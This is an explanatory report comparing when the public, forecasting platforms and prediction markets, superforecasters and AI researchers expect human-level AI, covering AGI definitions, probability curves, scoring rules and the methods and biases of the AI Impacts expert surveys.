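# When will human-level AI arrive? Forecasts by the public, prediction markets and AI researchers compared

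## What the three groups are asked, and how their forecasts are read and scored

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do what people can do. Most forecasters call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions differ considerably. Three groups have forecast when it will arrive: members of the public in opinion polls, people who trade on prediction markets or enter probabilities on forecasting websites, and AI researchers in surveys.

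In 2023, US adults expected human-level AI much sooner than AI researchers did. Their median guess was two years for AGI and five for human-level AI, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that AI researchers that autumn gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. But in spring 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked about a precise milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public gave the latest median date for it, 2037, while experts gave 2030.

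### Polls, platforms and markets

Pollsters typically ask each person for one guess. The 2023 poll, part of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, asked about several types of AI, in wording that began "If you had to guess, how many years from now". The survey supplied no definitions, as Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* notes, so respondents had to decide for themselves what the names meant. They could also answer that a type of AI would never arrive, and the published medians exclude those who did.

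Surveys of AI researchers use more detailed questions. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. The questions on human-level performance included a written definition, and each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities rather than one date. These respondents know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues note that they may not be good at forecasting, which is a separate skill.

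Metaculus, the best-known forecasting platform, takes probabilities from anyone who signs up. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when it is settled, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. It scores every forecaster once the outcome is known, which creates a record of accuracy that an ordinary poll lacks.

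Metaculus is a forecasting platform, although journalists often mistakenly call it a prediction market. Its forecasters "do not buy shares or stake any money" (Metaculus, *Less Noise, More Truth*), whereas users of prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket do both. On these markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 44 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 44%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons why this estimate is only rough: a long-range contract ties up the buyer's money until it settles, and a rich trader can move the price when few others are trading.

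Superforecasters don't fit neatly into any of the three groups. They are people with strong records on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical ones, and research organisations recruit them to answer the same questions as AI experts. Most of them don't know much about AI. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at predicting next year's politics carries over to a radically new technology. It also worries that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually keen on AI to begin with.

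### The definitions side by side

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or similar concepts, ranging up to AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The table below shows five with forecast dates or market prices. Two come from the survey by Grace and colleagues: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labor, which concerns occupations. The third comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

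The test battery comes from a Metaculus question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Its criteria, which also govern Manifold's market of the same title, include a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges try to catch the machine out in conversation. For the company announcement, the wording and prices come from an undated listing, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*

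| Definition | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| All occupations (full automation of labor) | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 2116 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| 90% of non-physical tasks | A commercial system beats professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (experts, 2026) |
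| Test battery | One system passes a set of tests that includes the Turing test and robotics | 2033 (Metaculus, February 2026) |
| Company announcement | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | After 2029 (traders, undated) |

Suppose a company other than OpenAI sells an AI model that works entirely through a computer. It outperforms strong professionals on 95% of the tasks in every desk job, but it costs twice as much as they do and cannot control a robot. The model easily meets the LEAP conditions, although the panel's question also requires a majority of panelists to agree that AGI exists. It does not qualify as HLMI, because people are still better at some desk work and nearly all physical work, and they are cheaper. It does not achieve full automation of labor, because it cannot replace surgeons or electricians, and it fails the robotics part of the Metaculus tests. The OpenAI contract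 pays nothing because the model belongs to another company.

A forecasting question can also resolve "yes" before human-level AI arrives. 80,000 Hours argues that a model could satisfy the Metaculus definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, since the criteria leave out long projects and new scientific insight. OpenAI could announce AGI by any standard it chose, and holders of the contract would collect even if the system failed every other test in the table.

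Small changes to a threshold can move the forecast date a long way. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

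Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability first existing, being widely used, and visibly affecting the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Grace and colleagues tried to fix the stage by telling respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some of the AI researchers may still have forecast adoption, since even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the instruction rules out.

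### Reading a date as a curve

Someone who thinks AGI might come in 2030 or in 2060 can express that by giving, for each year, the chance that it will have arrived by then, instead of naming a single year. Plotted against time, these chances form a cumulative probability curve, which never falls. The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, and the quartiles are the years in which it crosses 25% and 75%.

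Market prices can provide points on such a curve. The Solflare listing showed a 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The median was therefore 2030 or later, but the prices alone don't show how much later.

For AI researchers, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which may not match a typical researcher's own 50% date. For example, if one person gives a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives 10%, their average curve is at 50% in 2035, although the first person's own 50% date is earlier and the second's is later.

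A median date alone omits much of the forecast, including the early part of the curve. The same average forecast that reached 50% in 2047 had already reached 10% in 2027, and a government might reasonably care more about the 10% date. The two dates can also move in opposite directions. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for full automation of labor moved earlier while the 10% date moved later.

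When an event could be delayed almost indefinitely, forecasts of its date often spread further after the median than before it. When 1,499 people had forecast on Barnett's question, Metaculus showed a median of 2030, quartiles of 2026 and 2038, and a 1.7% chance that the event would come after 2199. The upper quartile was twice as far from the median as the lower one.

Some medians also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 date is the median forecast for when that will happen, assuming it does. Half of 80% is 40%, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, which gives about 60% overall, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because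 medians from two questions don't strictly multiply. The AIMS medians have a similar condition because they leave out everyone who answered "never".

### Scoring forecasts of an event still to come

A forecaster can build up a track record on AGI before anyone agrees that it has arrived. The simplest evidence comes from forecast dates that have passed. If AGI hasn't arrived by a certain year, that counts heavily against a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance by then, but only slightly against one who gave it 10%. This works only if people can tell whether AGI has arrived. In 2023, the public's median guess was that AGI was two years away. That date passed in 2025, but nobody can mark the guess right or wrong because the poll did not define AGI.

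Intermediate milestones are easier to check. LEAP panelists forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The evaluation group METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, just before the survey closed, METR estimated one model's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a broader survey, with questions on benchmarks, company revenue and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

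Forecasters can also point to their results on unrelated questions. One measure of those results is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Metaculus reports that events to which its community gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

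Scores reward both calibration and the willingness to commit. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened encourages them to exaggerate. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. Someone who honestly gives a 17% chance of a six averages 0.72 under this rule, while someone who claims 5% averages 0.80. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe.

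*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the formulas for two common scoring rules. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The logarithmic score, in the form Metaculus uses, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

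A real case shows how they differ. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Rounded to 2% and 9%, their forecasts score as follows, alongside a coin-flip forecast.

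| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Log score, event happens | Brier score, event doesn't happen | Log score, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | −3.91 | 0.0004 | −0.02 |
| 9% | 0.83 | −2.41 | 0.0081 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Both groups did badly by the Brier score, and their scores differ by only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their logarithmic scores differ by 1.5, because that difference depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts gave the outcome 4.5 times the probability that the other group did. The two scoring methods diverge more at lower probabilities. A forecast of 0.2% would have had a Brier score of 0.996, hardly worse than the lower forecast's 0.96, but a logarithmic score of −6.2. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because they are more sensitive to probabilities below 10% and above 90%. But a forecast of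 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so the site only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

The result of one question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If no AI had won gold by then, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate across the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

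It is also unclear how much accuracy on short-range questions should increase trust in someone's forecasts for later decades. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A more direct test will come in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

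## AI researchers' dates for human-level AI in the surveys of 2016 to 2024

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the early polls of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Some people feared superintelligent machines within a few decades and others dismissed the idea as science fiction, so the two wanted to find out what experts thought. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 produced later dates, around 2060, but in 2023 AI researchers gave 2047, which is within the range from the earlier poll.

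Other teams have surveyed AI researchers since, including Zhang and colleagues in 2019. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main questions have stayed almost identical, so changes in the forecast dates are unlikely to come from the wording.

### Who took part

AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published at certain venues and whose contact details it can find, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 352 and 738 responses respectively. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the mailing list to around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 responded. Grace, replying to critics of the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, puts the 2023 response rate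 at 15%, counting everyone who answered at least one question. About 14% reached the end.

The team paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on the dangers of AI.

Grace and colleagues checked whether AI Impacts had changed the result by adding venues that brought in a different kind of researcher. They found that people from the four new venues held similar opinions to people from the original two.

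No respondent saw every question, because the team assigned many questions at random to keep the survey short. In 2023, many more people were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than about full automation of labor. The published dates are based on 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for full automation.

### What the researchers had to answer

The HLMI question was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents had to ignore any task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".

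The questions on full automation of labor had more steps. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next they thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable. They received the same instructions about human advantages and feasibility, but were not told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

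Both questions came in two formats. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone arriving to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed years and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 for full automation). Each person kept the same format throughout.

### The dates in each survey

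Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*2022 AI expert survey results*, the first report on the 2022 survey, gave 2059 for HLMI, and the team revised this to 2060 after cleaning the data further. Either way, the date had hardly changed since 2016. Researchers in 2016 expected to wait 45 years for an even chance of HLMI, and those in 2022 expected to wait 37. Most of that eight-year drop came from the six years that passed between the surveys.

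The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found both changes statistically significant among respondents who had the fixed-probabilities format. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and governments began to discuss regulating AI, but the survey can't show whether those events changed people's minds. Forecasts for single tasks moved only one year earlier on average, although respondents already expected most of those tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move.

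AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and heard from 1,580 researchers. Its web page on the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That suggests the dates moved earlier again, but the page does not give the new medians for HLMI or full automation. In October 2025 AI Impacts was still promising the results soon, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues treated 2047 and 2116 as the latest figures from a large survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, linked to the full report in October 2026, nearly two years after the survey.

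### From three answers to one date

Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of HLMI will reach 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. Those were the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format in 2023. The analysts fit a gamma curve to the three points, in which the chance of arrival within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1 / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*)) ∫₀^*t* *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

*k* controls the curve's shape, *θ* stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. For each respondent, a computer finds the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three points.

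The analysts then average all these curves, giving the two question formats equal weight. In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for HLMI crosses 50% after 24 years.

This date differs from the average of the respondents' own 50% dates, as an example with two people shows. An optimist gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a sceptic gives it a 50% chance within 80. If both have the simplest gamma curve, with *k* = 1, each person's probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is that person's median.

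| Years from now | Optimist | Sceptic | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| 37 | 72% | 27% | 50% |
| 50 | 82% | 35% | 59% |
| 80 | 94% | 50% | 72% |

The average of the optimist's and the sceptic's medians is 50 years, but the combined curve, which is the mean of their two curves, crosses 50% after 37 years because the optimist's curve rises steeply in the early decades. If the sceptic's median moved from 80 years to 800, the average of the medians would rise to 410 years, but the combined curve would still cross 50% after 79 years.

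Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw answers from 2023. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For full automation of labor, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. A few respondents had evidently entered enormous numbers, so a direct average of the years would mostly reflect their answers.

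The gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match all three of a respondent's points and sometimes misrepresents what the person said. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve was at 99.98% by then. Most of the fits were acceptable, though, and the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly.

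The flatter the combined curve is where it crosses 50%, the more a small shift in opinion moves the date. Rerunning the original method, Adamczewski found that the HLMI curve climbs from 20% to 50% between 2031 and 2047. The curve for full automation makes the same climb between 2051 and 2110 (the rerun put its 50% date slightly before the published 2116) and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. A shift of five percentage points in average opinion would therefore move the HLMI date by about three years and the full automation date by ten or more. This probably explains some of the large swings in the full automation date, which moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023.

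### Why similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

In all three surveys, the date for full automation of labor came more than sixty years after the date for HLMI. The two dates ought to be close, because a job is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. The team assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to more cautious people answering the question about full automation.

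In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". The blogger suggested that respondents had not thought very hard and had answered as if life would go on at its normal pace. That may be so, but the objection treats full automation as something society might put off, whereas the survey asked only when machines could do the work. Read literally, the answers are even harder to make sense of, because full automation in the survey's sense does not require anyone to adopt the machines.

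Grace and her co-authors don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations in their preprint. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would hold up science. Respondents who expect a war or a collapse to delay research would therefore give a later date for full automation. But to push the 50% date back by most of a century, they would have to think a very long disruption quite likely, and the survey contains no direct evidence that they do.

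The preceding questions are a more promising explanation. Before answering about full automation, respondents had already considered surgeons and truck drivers and tried to think of the job that would be automated last. Someone with a hard-to-automate job in mind is likely to give a late date. Someone asked about "every task" has no such example and may picture a typical task instead of the hardest one.

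Grace and colleagues also suggest that people associate occupations, more than tasks, with physical work. The respondents' own examples don't fit this very well, as these AI researchers seem to have thought of jobs rather like their own. When the team sorted the jobs that respondents had named as likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest group was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56).

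Finally, some respondents may have forecast when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. The team had seen signs of such differences in interpretation when it tested the questions on volunteers.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI than to the 93 years from the one about full automation. It is only limited support for the HLMI date, since a single area such as computer vision could reach human level long before machines can do everything. The calculation also ignores any acceleration, which would bring the date forward, and 60% of respondents said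 that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

Answers also depend heavily on whether the question fixes the probabilities or the years. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. The raw answers that Adamczewski published show the same split. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format, but only 30% in the fixed-years format. The gap is wider for full automation, with medians of 50% within 70 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 10% within 50 years in the fixed-years format.

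Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally because they do not know which is more accurate. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between 2040, the forecast from one half of the sample, and 2057, the forecast from the other. The shift towards earlier dates since 2022 looks more reliable, because even the fixed-years respondents of 2023 expected a shorter wait, at 34 years, than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

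### One date for tasks and occupations together

Most works that give a date from the 2023 survey leave out the later one, for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six would learn that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2047, but not that a similar question produced a date of 2116.

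Adamczewski's reanalysis treats the two questions as two ways of asking the same thing and pools the answers. More people had answered the question about tasks, so the reanalysis resamples the answers about occupations to give both questions equal weight. It also combines the curves by taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean. The resulting forecast gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

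The median curve for full automation starts lower than the mean curve, rises faster and finishes higher. For the early years, most respondents give full automation almost no chance while a few give it a high one, which raises the mean but not the median. For later years, most are nearly certain of it, but a minority who answer near 0% lower the mean. The answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so hardly anyone gives a probability near the mean.

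Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. A practical advantage of the median is that it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

The obvious objection to pooling is that if half the sample took "full automation" to mean adoption, the combined curve mixes forecasts of two separate events, and 2073 is not the date of either. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call the experts' opinion undefined, given how much it depends on the wording. The argument for pooling anyway is that Grace's team already pools answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, despite the large difference between them, and that people will quote a headline number whether or not the analysts supply a good one. This is a reasonable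 argument about how to report the survey, but it doesn't show what the respondents had in mind. Anyone who needs a forecast of what machines will be able to do, rather than what employers will do with them, still has to decide which question the researchers understood better.

The reanalysis is more convincing about how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines would be able to do everything by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. The band that Grace and colleagues draw around their average curve is narrow because the large number of respondents let them measure the average very precisely. It is easy to misread as a sign of agreement, which it doesn't measure. Adamczewski would rather drop the 50% date and say that full automation is unlikely by 2048 and probable by 2103.

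The respondents may not realise how much their dates differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

### Who didn't answer, and what the answers are worth

About 17,000 of the 20,000 researchers contacted for the 2023 survey did not reply. If those who expect rapid progress were more likely to reply, the published dates are earlier than the whole group would have given.

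AI Impacts defends the survey's 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in that analysis was 26%, but surveys with very long mailing lists tended to have lower rates, and one with over 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 50% more respondents and a response rate of 4%. These comparisons make 15% look respectable, but a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so the checks on who replied matter more.

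Dropping out was not a serious problem in the 2023 survey, so any distortion has to come from people who never started it. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

For this survey, the team could compare respondents with non-respondents on a few characteristics it could look up. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Had they replied at the same rate as others, the combined date would have been slightly earlier than 2047, whereas critics worry that the missing replies would have made it later. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

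For the most direct check, which concerned enthusiasm for the subject, AI Impacts excluded everyone who had given more than a little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad stayed at 5%. This is good evidence that worried respondents did not create the survey's best-known finding about risk. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because a researcher can expect HLMI soon without having worried about extinction. The vague invitation has the same limitation, because AI Impacts left out the questions about risk but told researchers that the survey was about AI progress, on which optimists and sceptics about timing differ.

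Grace says that some people probably refuse on principle. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and of the 12 who used it, two objected to the consequences they expected from this sort of research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to support a conclusion. Grace suggests measuring the remaining bias by paying a random group much more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ.

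Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might forecast badly, because forecasting is not their profession and the date of HLMI also depends on investment, politics and the supply of chips. AI Impacts largely agrees, calling the predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and noting that the answers vary so widely that the typical individual must be quite far off, whether or not the group as a whole is.

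AI Impacts defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the openly stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but it doesn't support the particular year 2047, and AI Impacts recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. The 2024 respondents already look far too cautious on at least one milestone. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, as Todd points out, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

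## How AI researchers' earlier forecasts turned out

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 machines would have a 30% success rate in his conversation test. People have predicted dates for human-level AI ever since, and many of those dates have passed. AI researchers have also forecast when AI would be able to do specific tasks, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry, and most of the dates they gave in 2016 have now passed.

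### Predictions from before 2012

Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected the predictions from literature published since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI.

To make the dates comparable, Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. For a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and for a prediction that gave a year with a 50% chance, that year. A survey of experts counted as one prediction, dated by its median answer. Armstrong didn't adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below human level or well above it, since the two kinds were about equally common.

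Just over a third of the predictions, 34 of 95, put AI 16 to 25 years away. The rest were so scattered that gaps of fifty years were common. One popular explanation for the cluster is that someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets credit for working on something relevant, with little risk that the date will pass during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 people whose lifespan they could estimate named a date within five years of their expected death.

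Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that these failed predictions had been for dates about as far ahead as the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by then only if its date was less than 42 years away.

The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. The label "expert authority" apparently meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment, even if the person making the prediction was not an expert. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and the roboticist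 Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

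Predictions that AI is a couple of decades away are most common among people who work on AGI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reached a similar result after cutting the list to 65 predictions, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated statements by the same person. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside the field who were not futurists. These groups had only 13, 16 and 6 people respectively.

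AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people, which gave dates roughly a decade later. Most forecasts on record from before 2012 are from people who chose to speak publicly. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons why published predictions lean early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and publishers prefer optimistic predictions. The same bias may explain the field's reputation for early overconfidence. All six statements from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, but *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, also from AI Impacts, notes that a larger survey from that period was not especially optimistic.

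### Ten tasks from the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys allow a fairer test because AI Impacts chose whom to ask. In 2016 it asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that many of the forecast dates fell within ten years and would show how reliable the experts were.

The blogger Scott Alexander scored these forecasts in a 2023 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, *Through a Glass Darkly*. He listed the median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys beside the year AI first did each task. The table below shows ten of the tasks. A forecast was too late if AI did the task before the median date, and too early if the date passed before AI did it. Alexander's record stops in mid-2023, so "at least" marks a task that was overdue at that point.

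| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Date reached, with evidence | Error in 2016 | Error in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019: Pluribus beat players including a World Series champion | None | 8 years too late |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 3 years too early | Not due by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 3 years too early | Not due by 2023 |
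| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021: Alexander's judgment | 5 years too late | 4 years too late |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023: Alexander's judgment | None | 2 years too late |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022: ChatGPT | 4 years too late | 10 years too late |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Not by mid-2023 | Not due by 2023 | Not due by 2023 |
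| Write a best-selling novel | 2046 | 2032 | Not by mid-2023 | Not due by 2023 | Not due by 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 1.5 years too early | Not due by 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 | Not by mid-2023 | Not due by 2023 | Not due by 2023 |

Alexander first judged the 2016 researchers' forecasts "just right". He counted six of the 32 tasks that AI did before the median forecast date and another six on which it was late. The published list shows eight late tasks if misses of a year or less are included. Angry Birds was the only task AI had not done by the date when the researchers were 90% sure it would.

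This good result depends partly on which forecasts Alexander used. AI Impacts' *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?* reports that the median respondent expected 28 of the tasks within ten years under one question format and 16 under the other. Alexander's list has 28, so it probably uses the more optimistic half of the answers. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gives 2026 for the history essay, which is three years too late, whereas the date Alexander used was exactly right. The choice of forecasts matters less for the overdue tasks. Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* reported forecasts of three years (2019) for Angry Birds and six years (2022) for laundry and StarCraft.

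The forecasts that were exactly right were also partly luck. As few as 24 people answered the questions about some of the 2016 tasks, and respondents evidently chose round numbers, since 15 of the 32 medians on Alexander's list are exactly ten years.

By December 2026, all 28 of those ten-year forecasts had come due. For nine of the tasks that AI had not done by mid-2023, including the Top 40 song and the 5 km race, the median forecast was 2026. The 2016 researchers' forecasts were too early for any of these tasks that AI still can't do, and about right or too late for the rest.

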